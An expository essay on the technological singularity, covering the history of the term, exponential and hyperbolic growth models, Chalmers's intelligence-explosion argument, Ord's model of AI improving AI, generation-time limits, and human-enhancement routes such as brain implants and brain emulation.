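# What a technological singularity might consist of: the competing mechanisms and the dispute over nanotechnology

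## What "singularity" means and what a scenario has to explain

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier expectations stop applying. Most writers who expect one think that machines more intelligent than people will cause it. Others have proposed that enhanced or copied human minds, or factories that can build more factories, could cause it.

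The word "singularity" entered the subject through two mathematicians, John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In a memorial article written after von Neumann died in 1957, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam described this trend but gave no mechanism for it.

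In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that he called an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected the process to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

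Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word to the mechanism. He had used "singularity" in a 1983 magazine column, but the version that spread was his 1993 talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by any of four routes, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the name because he expected a point where people would have to discard their old models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had already felt this, since those who extrapolated most carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

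Vinge quoted both von Neumann and Good, and criticized each. He thought von Neumann seemed to be describing ordinary progress, without superhuman minds. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Several predictions under one name

Vinge's essay contains at least three separate predictions, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in 1998. Verticality is the claim that technological development will become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create minds that greatly exceed human performance in nearly every field of thought. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody living before the event can know much about what comes after it, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge appeared to believe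 all three. If the first two came true and the third failed, we could say either that no singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom regarded this choice as purely verbal but still worth settling, since people who choose differently will misunderstand each other.

Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, classified the meanings differently in the 1990s. He used "transcension" for a change in which people become, or give way to, something more than human; "prediction horizon" for the date beyond which forecasts fail; and "inflexion point" for the moment when progress is fastest, just before it begins to slow down. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings in the literature. He thought most of the discussion fell into three groups, which he credited Bostrom with noticing: accelerating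 change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted people by what they argue. In a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he described three schools and gave each of them a core claim and a stronger one:

- Accelerating Change. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so that a forecaster can say with fair precision when particular inventions will arrive.
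- Event Horizon. The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future much stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know where a chess program will move you would have to play as well as it does.
- Intelligence Explosion. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

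The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. For example, someone who extends the present trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, has to deny both that the period is unpredictable and that the new minds would make progress faster than the old trend.

Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion point as a bare definition with no premises and no conclusion. This seems too harsh, because Sandberg's review contains an argument for it. The argument's premise, which may be false, is that the universe contains only a finite stock of useful facts. Call that stock K and the facts already known X. Discoveries help with further discoveries but also use up the stock, so knowledge grows as dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where r is a constant. Growth is nearly exponential at first, is fastest when half the facts are known, and then slows as X approaches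 K. On this view, the singularity is the historically brief transition from almost no technology to knowledge of nearly everything there is to discover.

Some of the trouble comes from the metaphor. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for example by going to infinity. In astronomy the word suggests a black hole, whose horizon no light can cross from inside. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) traces the technological sense to the black hole, and holds that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That origin is doubtful for von Neumann and Ulam, since "essential singularity" is a stock term in the theory of complex functions, but it fits Vinge's opaque wall much better. The mathematical picture leads readers to expect a curve that shoots upwards and the black hole a limit on what anyone can foresee, though a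 future could easily have one without the other.

The economist Robin Hanson has described such a future in a model of machine intelligence, which Sandberg summarises. Computers at first make human workers more productive and later become cheap enough to replace them. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as it does now and doubles in months, partly because manufacturers can produce extra machine workers to meet demand, whereas humans take years to grow up. No machine in the model needs to think better than a person, so the model has verticality without superintelligence. It also fits unpredictability poorly, because Hanson uses standard economic tools to get definite results, including that human wages fall along with the price of computers. This future could count as a singularity under Accelerating Change but not under Intelligence Explosion.

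Writers have also rejected other parts of the singularity idea. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the next step need not matter more than earlier rises in complexity did.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Claims about speed need some mathematics, because two quite different kinds of growth both look like a curve bending upwards. Let x be a quantity that helps to produce more of itself, such as population, knowledge or computing power. In the simplest case the rate of increase is proportional to the amount already there:

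dx/dt = kx

Here k is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. The doubling time of x is always 0.69/k. Money grows this way at a fixed rate of compound interest. An exponential curve has no special point. Whenever someone draws it up to the present day, the past looks flat and the present looks steep. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity" while describing the transition as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. The growth he described is accelerating change without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

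Now let the returns increase slightly:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

where ε is any number above zero. Doubling x now more than doubles its rate of increase, so every doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^ε. If x starts at x₀, the solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/ε), with T = 1/(εk·x₀^ε)

As t approaches T, the denominator goes to zero and x goes to infinity. This is called hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time shrinks so quickly that x reaches infinity at a finite date.

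The case ε = 1 is the easiest to follow, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten doublings, x has grown about a thousandfold and roughly a day and a half remains. After twenty, it has grown about a millionfold and two minutes remain. After thirty, it has grown about a billionfold and about a tenth of a second remains. With a constant doubling time of two years, the same billionfold increase would take sixty years.

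Any ε above zero produces a singularity, though a smaller ε delays it. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough, and went on to check smaller ones. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and found that, in suitable units, x becomes infinite at time n. If the first doubling takes two years, an ε of 0.1 puts the singularity about 30 years away, and an ε of 0.01 about 290 years away.

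Growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date. Moravec also tried equations in which x grows only a little faster than in proportion to itself, such as dx/dt = x(1 + log x), and got a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. When he squared the logarithm, the singularity returned. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general test, which is whether the times needed for every further increment of growth, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. Doublings can keep getting shorter and still fail this test. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total has no upper bound. The difference may matter less in practice. With a first doubling of two years, as before, this sequence reaches a billionfold increase in eight years, compared with just under four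 for the hyperbola.

No physical quantity can keep growing hyperbolically until it becomes infinite. One reason is that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. A new machine has to exist before it can help to build its successor, and a new person has to grow up before having children or ideas. Infinite growth by a finite date requires this interval to shrink towards zero, which is impossible for any process that moves matter or signals. The other reason is that the quantity itself is limited, or at least how it can grow is. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light gains access to a volume that increases only as the cube of time, so, as Sandberg points out, growth that depends on resources must eventually become slower than exponential. Knowledge may escape the shortage of resources for longer, but physics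 also limits how much information a region of space can hold.

World population shows both the strength and the weakness of such an equation. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that more people produce more ideas, and that better technology then supports more people. In his model, population grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is the case ε = 1. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolas to the historical record, and Sandberg reports that they claimed a good fit, but population has not followed the curve since 1970. The physicist Sergei Kapitza later removed the singularity from the equation by accounting for the generation time, which limits how fast humans can reproduce.

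Some economists reject any equation for knowledge that reaches infinity in finite time, which leaves them with an exponent of exactly 1. Sandberg thinks this requirement is unwarranted, since a simplified model of a complicated process doesn't need to hold forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists read as marking where the theory stops applying. On this reading, T is a date before which something missing from the equation has to take over, perhaps a resource limit, a new kind of growth or a collapse. The equation can still be right about the years before. It may even be right about most of the growth, because a hyperbola fits so many doublings into so little time. In the four-year example, a curve that holds only until two minutes before the end still gives a millionfold increase.

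Historical growth may not have been hyperbolic at all. When Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world product over two million years, a hyperbola fit worse than a short series of exponentials, with doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. On that reading, the growth rate stays steady for long periods and then jumps, and the next jump needs its own cause, which extending the curve does not identify.

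### Four questions for any scenario

The scenarios that writers have proposed differ a great deal in their machinery, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. What feeds back on what? Good's answer is that design skill produces machines with more design skill. Kremer's is that people produce ideas that support more people. Some scenarios have no loop. Sandberg describes one in which machine ability climbs in a straight line from a very low start. Observers barely notice it until it passes through the narrow human range, and then it seems to come from nowhere, although nothing has accelerated.

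2. How fast does it go? The answer depends on the time for one trip round the loop, and on whether that time shrinks as the process continues. Sandberg notes that writers have placed the transition on timescales as different as those of computer operations, hardware development, human life and history. A scenario that gives no generation time has not really said anything about speed.

3. What limits it? Materials or energy may run short, useful discoveries may get harder to find, or some step in the loop may refuse to speed up with the rest. It matters a lot whether the limit bites after three doublings or after thirty.

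4. Is the result a singularity, or only rapid change? Vinge had a firm view: "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He was prepared to count a human-like mind running at very high speed as a weak form of superhumanity, but not faster growth by itself. He also sketched the world in which the event never comes. Hardware becomes very powerful and then stops improving, because nobody can automate the design work that further progress needs. People might see it as a golden age, he wrote, and it would also be the end of progress. By his test, an economy that doubles every month is not a singularity unless greater-than-human minds come with it.

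## Machine intelligence that improves machine intelligence

Good's intelligence explosion is the oldest of the proposed mechanisms, and most later arguments about a singularity either build on it or attack it. He had worked out its main parts a few years before his 1965 paper. Good (1962) thought the main problem might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, and a baby Newton or better would cost a small percentage more than that. People could then school this machine, explain how it was built, and have it design a larger and much more economical successor. He expected science to develop explosively from there.

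Improving machine intelligence can mean two different things. A larger machine might think better, while a more economical one would let people run many more machines for the same money, even if each thought no better than before. Much of the later disagreement comes from people establishing one of these improvements and claiming the other.

The 1965 argument, as people usually repeat it, also has a small gap. An ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't obviously follow that it can improve on itself. The missing step is that people designed it. If it can design a machine better than the best one people could design, then it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning has to hold for each successor, and most of the difficulty with the argument comes from this requirement.

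### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as premises so that opponents could see exactly what they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the best human mind as that mind is above a mouse's. The argument then runs:

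1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three are qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to forbid the research. Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so his conclusion is much weaker than Vinge's forecast and would still be right if superintelligence arrived in 2200.

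Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, ought to manage it faster. Chalmers accepts that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat, but thinks the evolutionary argument still makes a reasonable case. He also sets aside the objection that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything. He measures intelligence here by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

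The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence every day, but doing it better doesn't produce cleverer children. Programmers, however, can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms. This seems a fair answer to the philosopher Max More, who argued in 1998 that human-level machines would have no special talent for raising their own intelligence. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone much smarter. But cognitive scientists have to work on a brain that nobody designed, while a machine's successors could start from the method that produced the machine. To reject the premise outright, someone would have to hold that intelligence peaks at about the human level, or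 that our ability to create it gives out exactly there, and neither is very plausible.

The intelligence explosion comes from the third premise. A step is the gap in intelligence between the first machine more intelligent than any human and its creator. If every machine that is a step above its creator can build another that is a step above itself, successive machines become more intelligent until one is superintelligent. If each step is a 10 per cent increase, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps.

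The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways it might fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling. Design skill may not rise with intelligence. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case the chain never ends, but its members never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

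Chalmers's argument works even if the thesis holds for only one kind of system over perhaps a hundred steps. It also works for any capacity, not just intelligence, if having more of it makes a system better at building systems that have it. This helps because many researchers doubt that "intelligence" refers to one measurable thing. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, which scientific ability may do and wisdom may not.

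The computer scientist Toby Walsh has asked why the human level should be special. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects his objections and the replies to them. On this one it cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who points out that a human can improve only her knowledge and methods, while a machine could also redesign its hardware. A simpler reply is that humans are the only kind of system known to be able to design AI, so a machine that matches them can help design it too. Chalmers allows that a less intelligent system could start the process if it were good at improving itself.

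The argument doesn't specify how long each step takes, which could be a week or a century. Chalmers justifies "soon after" with an extra premise, that machines of this kind will run on hardware much faster than a brain. This premise introduces a second kind of explosion.

### Faster minds and better minds

In a speed explosion, minds run ever faster without becoming capable of better ideas. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described one in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years. If the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the time needed for the next, and speed goes to infinity after four years.

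Chalmers notes that either explosion, of speed or of intelligence, could happen without the other, though they work well together. In his example, each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as the first ones and 2.6 times as intelligent, so most of the early change is in speed even when the two explosions are combined.

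Walsh objects that speed is not enough by itself, since a dog could think as fast as you like and still lose at chess to any decent human player. Everitt and colleagues answer with Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. This reply only works if the machine starts with the right abilities. Great speed would be extremely useful in a machine that could already design chips, but it would not give a machine that ability. A speed explosion therefore needs something like Chalmers's first premise to hold before it can begin.

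The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked who would be in a position to notice the difference. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world that receives more and more computing power, and what happens depends on where the power goes:

- If it speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for the inhabitants, except that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see everything inside get faster until they can no longer follow it.
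- If it speeds up only the minds, each of them can think for longer about everything it observes. Its decisions should improve, perhaps up to some limit that the available information sets.
- If it speeds up only the surroundings, the minds receive more information for each decision and have less time to think about it.
- If it pays for additional minds, no individual gets any smarter. The society may still produce more inventions per year, and perhaps it becomes more intelligent as a whole, in the way an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter sees no clear evidence that larger groups make better decisions.

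He concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion and that, even if intelligence did explode, possibly nobody would observe it. This matters less to anyone who cares about effects, because a thousand years of competent engineering completed in a very short time would change the outside world however the engineers experienced it.

Hutter also takes seriously the idea that intelligence has a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no mind can improve on. Chess has one too, although finding it would take far too much computation. He helped to develop a general measure that scores any agent by how well it can be expected to do across all possible environments, weighted towards the simpler ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the top score belongs to a theoretical agent that no computer could fully implement. Such a score cannot go to infinity, but if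 the scale is changed from I to 1/(1 − I), the score of a chess program that improves steadily towards perfection goes to infinity on the day it becomes perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible for chess. He doubts that people are already near the top of the general scale but says he can't rule it out.

### Harder problems for better designers

In a 1998 reply to Vinge, Hanson argued that smarter designers would not necessarily make progress faster. He thought many people were picturing a single engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. Each success shortens the time needed for the next, so the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity by a finite date. This assumes that the task stays equally hard, which Hanson saw no reason to expect, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and another year of education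 eventually adds less than the year before. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but the problems had also become harder, and the pace of progress in chips had stayed the same.

He also argued on economic grounds that a cheaper way of doing calculations lowers some costs and raises world output once, but doesn't necessarily make output grow faster from then on.

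It helps to put numbers on this. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out a suitable model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026. It begins with a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−b)

where k is the productivity of research. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the results. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, technology can't even keep up exponential growth, which is more or less what Hanson would expect.

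Now let AI systems do the research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much work they get out of a given amount of computing. With a stock of computing power C, the amount of research labour is C × A. Better software means more researchers. Putting this into the equation, and taking λ = 1 to begin with, the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = k · C · A^(1−b)

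If C stays fixed, the pattern of growth depends on b. When b is 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(b−1) times as long as the one before, so growth is faster than exponential when b is below 1 and slower when it is above 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.25 |
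|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.19 times |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 164 years |

With b = 0.8, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity after 7.7 years. With b = 1.25, software keeps improving forever, but A never becomes infinite. The two values are close enough that the error range of a noisy estimate of b could easily include both.

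The model already includes Hanson's main point, since ideas get harder to find whenever b is above zero. He needs the stronger claim that they get harder fast enough to cancel the growth in labour. His examples don't quite show this, because better computers helped chip engineers without producing more of them, whereas better software in the model adds workers. This difference also bears on his point about a one-time gain, because each gain in the model adds to the workforce that looks for the next. But a value of b below 1 also needs justification, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis more or less assumes one.

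Duplicated effort makes an explosion harder to achieve. When λ is below 1, growth accelerates only if b < λ. If λ is 0.7, b = 0.8 is no longer low enough, and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last.

In this model A measures efficiency, so the number of human-level researchers grows, or their speed does. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent. That seems right if intelligence can be improved in the same way. But the best-developed mathematics in the subject still describes the more economical machine in Good's request and leaves out the one that thinks better. By Vinge's standard, this explosion would produce only the weak form of superhumanity.

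### How long each generation takes

The equations above treat feedback as continuous, as if every improvement helped with the next one immediately. In practice, each improvement takes a generation time, which for AI covers designing, training and testing the new system. Ord focuses on this delay and shows that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the endless series of generation times has a finite sum and the improvements have no upper bound.

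The condition on time is much harder to meet than the one on capability, and huge improvements can't make up for missing it. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the times add up without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies capability by an astronomically growing factor. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, capability does reach infinity in finite time, although this process is far less impressive for any practical purpose.

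If there is a minimum generation time, a singularity in the mathematical sense cannot happen, whatever the value of b. Growth can still be very fast. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and that generations take 16 months, then 8, 4 and 2, and then one month each. If the times kept halving instead, capability would become infinite after 32 months. With the one-month minimum, capability at that point is 64 times its starting level, and a year later it is about 260,000 times that level.

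Ord expects growth in any real explosion to have the same general shape, starting out exponential at the pace of human researchers. It would become faster than exponential as AI takes over the work and generations get shorter. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential, then level off as capability approaches a ceiling. The type of chip, the type of algorithm or a shortage of training data could set that ceiling below the limit of intelligence itself, and growth could reach it early.

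More's 1998 reply to Vinge makes a similar point. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, find money, and deal with slower people and organisations. He predicted a surge rather than a singularity, with large gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries. This is a strong objection to the view that everything changes overnight, but a much weaker one to Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step.

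The time needed for experiments and training runs limits how much faster thinking can speed up AI research. Say a generation takes twelve months, with eight for thinking and programming and four for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the whole cycle still takes just over four months, so research is about three times as fast as before. To speed it up further, AI would have to shorten the training as well. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered the possibility that each generation of AI finds ways to train the next one faster, so that the generation time keeps falling. They don't suggest that this could go on indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach some hard minimum.

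Even a fixed speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a decade of progress at the old pace would happen every year. This would not be a singularity by the mathematical definition, but that might matter little to a government that needs three years to pass a law.

### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI could improve AI through several loops, which take very different amounts of time to complete. The fastest use only software. A system can rewrite its own scaffold, the surrounding program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system capable, and repeatedly rewriting it around an unchanged model would probably stop helping quite soon. Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, take months but improve much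 more of the system.

In the software-only variant, computing resources (C) stay fixed. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible under this condition, even with better algorithms, though he offered no calculation. In Ord's model, an explosion happens whenever b is below λ, for as long as the model holds. The model can't hold forever, because any given set of chips has a best possible program. Nobody knows how far today's programs are from that limit.

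The other loops increase C. AI could design better chips for existing factories. This takes longer than changing software, because someone has to manufacture and install the chips before the next generation of AI can use them. AI could also develop new manufacturing methods. Ord gives the example of a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on current chips, and estimates that such a loop would take decades. Finally, AI could help build more factories to make more of the existing chips. How fast that could happen depends on how much of the construction can be automated, so this loop belongs with the other schemes for self-expanding production.

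The slow loops can support the fast one. When b = 1.25, software progress slows down on its own. If the supply of computing power rises by 19 per cent during each software doubling, the doubling time stays constant, and if it rises faster than that, progress accelerates. So a fairly ordinary expansion of chip production might keep software growing exponentially. But when the doublings are short, 19 per cent more computing power per doubling may be much more than the factories can supply. If software doubled every month, computing power would have to grow about eightfold every year to keep up.

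### Measuring the loop

People have been using AI to improve AI for about a decade. Ord cites a 2016 project in which machine learning found better algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 system that discovered more efficient ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in a neural network. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's own report on the model, the AI company Anthropic described in 2026 how its models help write the code for new ones. The same year the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch, a program in which an AI runs experiments to improve an AI system step by step. These cases show that the loop exists, though people still do part of the work. We can't infer b from them, because AI could do a large share of the research however quickly ideas get harder to find.

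Accelerating growth in AI capability is not enough to show that an explosion is coming. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. On the usual economic model, this would mean hyperbolic growth. But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year and still be finite at every later date. Ord goes further and argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out growth towards infinity, because slow growth now can be followed by faster growth later. He would still count returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against.

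The question of whether progress is accelerating may not have a single answer, because it depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

In 2025 the research organisation METR introduced the time horizon, now a widely used measure of general ability. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, and perhaps faster. METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours, so it can't estimate horizons longer than that. The measure would have a problem even with longer tasks, because it behaves somewhat like an engineer's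 mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops making mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

The gap could be large, because much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, which are plentiful in mathematics and coding. Where nobody can write such a check, progress may level off even with unlimited computing power. An explosion in checkable skills might then stop well short of the superintelligence in Chalmers's third premise, unless those skills are enough to invent a better way of learning the rest.

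Because growth curves are such poor guides, Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on checkable problems. Companies can record these times without agreeing on what intelligence is. If the times stopped falling, growth towards infinity would be impossible for as long as they held steady, but growth could still be fast enough to be dangerous.

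## Enhanced, networked and copied human minds

Three of the four routes in Vinge's essay start from people. Computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become so close that we would have to consider the users superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge called the first two intelligence amplification and thought they were probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest problems are already solved in people. His list leaves out whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as its owner does. Other writers have worked it out in far more detail than those three routes.

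### Networks and their users

Better networks let people and computers do more together. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted software that treated a team as one organism, for instance by keeping the team on one subject and separating each member's expertise from their ego. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all the projects he listed.

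Engineers use networks to design better networks, which creates a feedback loop, but each cycle includes people who have to read, argue and learn, and they do this about as fast as they always did. Suppose a new research tool takes a year to develop, and people spend half of that time thinking. Even if the network made everything else instantaneous, the next tool would still take six months. A network can also add more people, but only up to a few billion, and Hutter's doubts about larger groups apply here too. Handing more of the thinking to computers would avoid these limits, but it would also turn this route into machine intelligence.

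### Interfaces to the brain

A direct link to the brain would let a person exchange information with a computer faster. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to some stroke patients, and that a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

Current implants are well below both figures. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a Neuralink implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which lets paralysed users control a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* (The Brighter Side of News) covers a trial of a different system, in which users type by attempting to move their fingers. The faster of two participants reached 110 characters a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong, while the other reached 47 characters a minute.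 With 30 symbols to choose from, 110 characters a minute is at most 9 bits per second.

These rates matter a great deal to people who have lost the use of their hands or voice. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) describes a man with motor neurone disease who can now talk through an implant for twelve hours at a stretch. But he has regained an ability that most people already have, and a healthy office worker can type faster than 110 characters a minute. The million-bit link has a similar problem, because it would use a nerve that already carries information from the eyes. Vinge knew this, and thought that adding a new high-bandwidth path would be far harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was still forming in the embryo. If so, each new model of the interface would have to be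 implanted in a new embryo.

Implants for adults avoid that delay but still need surgery and years of follow-up. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander) reports that the most advanced companies are only now moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials, the larger studies that regulators use to decide on approval. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that the safety evidence is fragmented, with small patient groups and incomplete long-term monitoring. If each generation of implants took five years to develop and test, there would be five generations in 25 years. The software that interprets the signals can improve much faster, but better software doesn't speed up the user's thinking.

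### Better brains by biology

Biological improvement is the only one of Vinge's routes that doesn't depend on better computers. Enhanced people would become better biologists and work out how to enhance the next generation further. Drugs might help adults a little, but large changes would probably have to begin in embryos, and the children would need to grow up and train before they could contribute.

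Suppose each generation takes 25 years and is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, as in the earlier example of Chalmers's steps. Three generations would take 75 years and raise intelligence by 33 per cent in total. The hundredfold increase, which needs 49 steps, would take 1,225 years. A machine that needed a year for each step would take 49 years. Even if biologists managed 50 per cent per generation, they would need 12 generations, or 300 years.

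Geneticists might eventually carry out several rounds of selection on cells in a dish, which would make the gain from each generation larger. The time between generations would not be much shorter, since the resulting children would have to grow up before anyone could see whether the changes had worked. A single generation of unusually able scientists could matter a great deal, but they might well spend their careers on machine intelligence.

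### Scanning and modelling a brain

Whole brain emulation copies a brain that has already matured, so the copy doesn't have to grow up. Zanichelli and colleagues use the definition from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). An emulation has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons, whereas a simulation only has to match its behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up.

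At present, scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it, though some writers have hoped that nanotechnology could scan a living brain from the inside. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.

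Researchers also need to record living neurons, because the wiring doesn't determine how each cell behaves. The table shows the state of the field in 2025, based on Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Neurons | Map of individual synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
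| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Up to about 100 with one probe |

The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them. Its data took up 1.4 petabytes, and data for a whole human brain at high resolution would need at least 2 zettabytes, over a million times as much.

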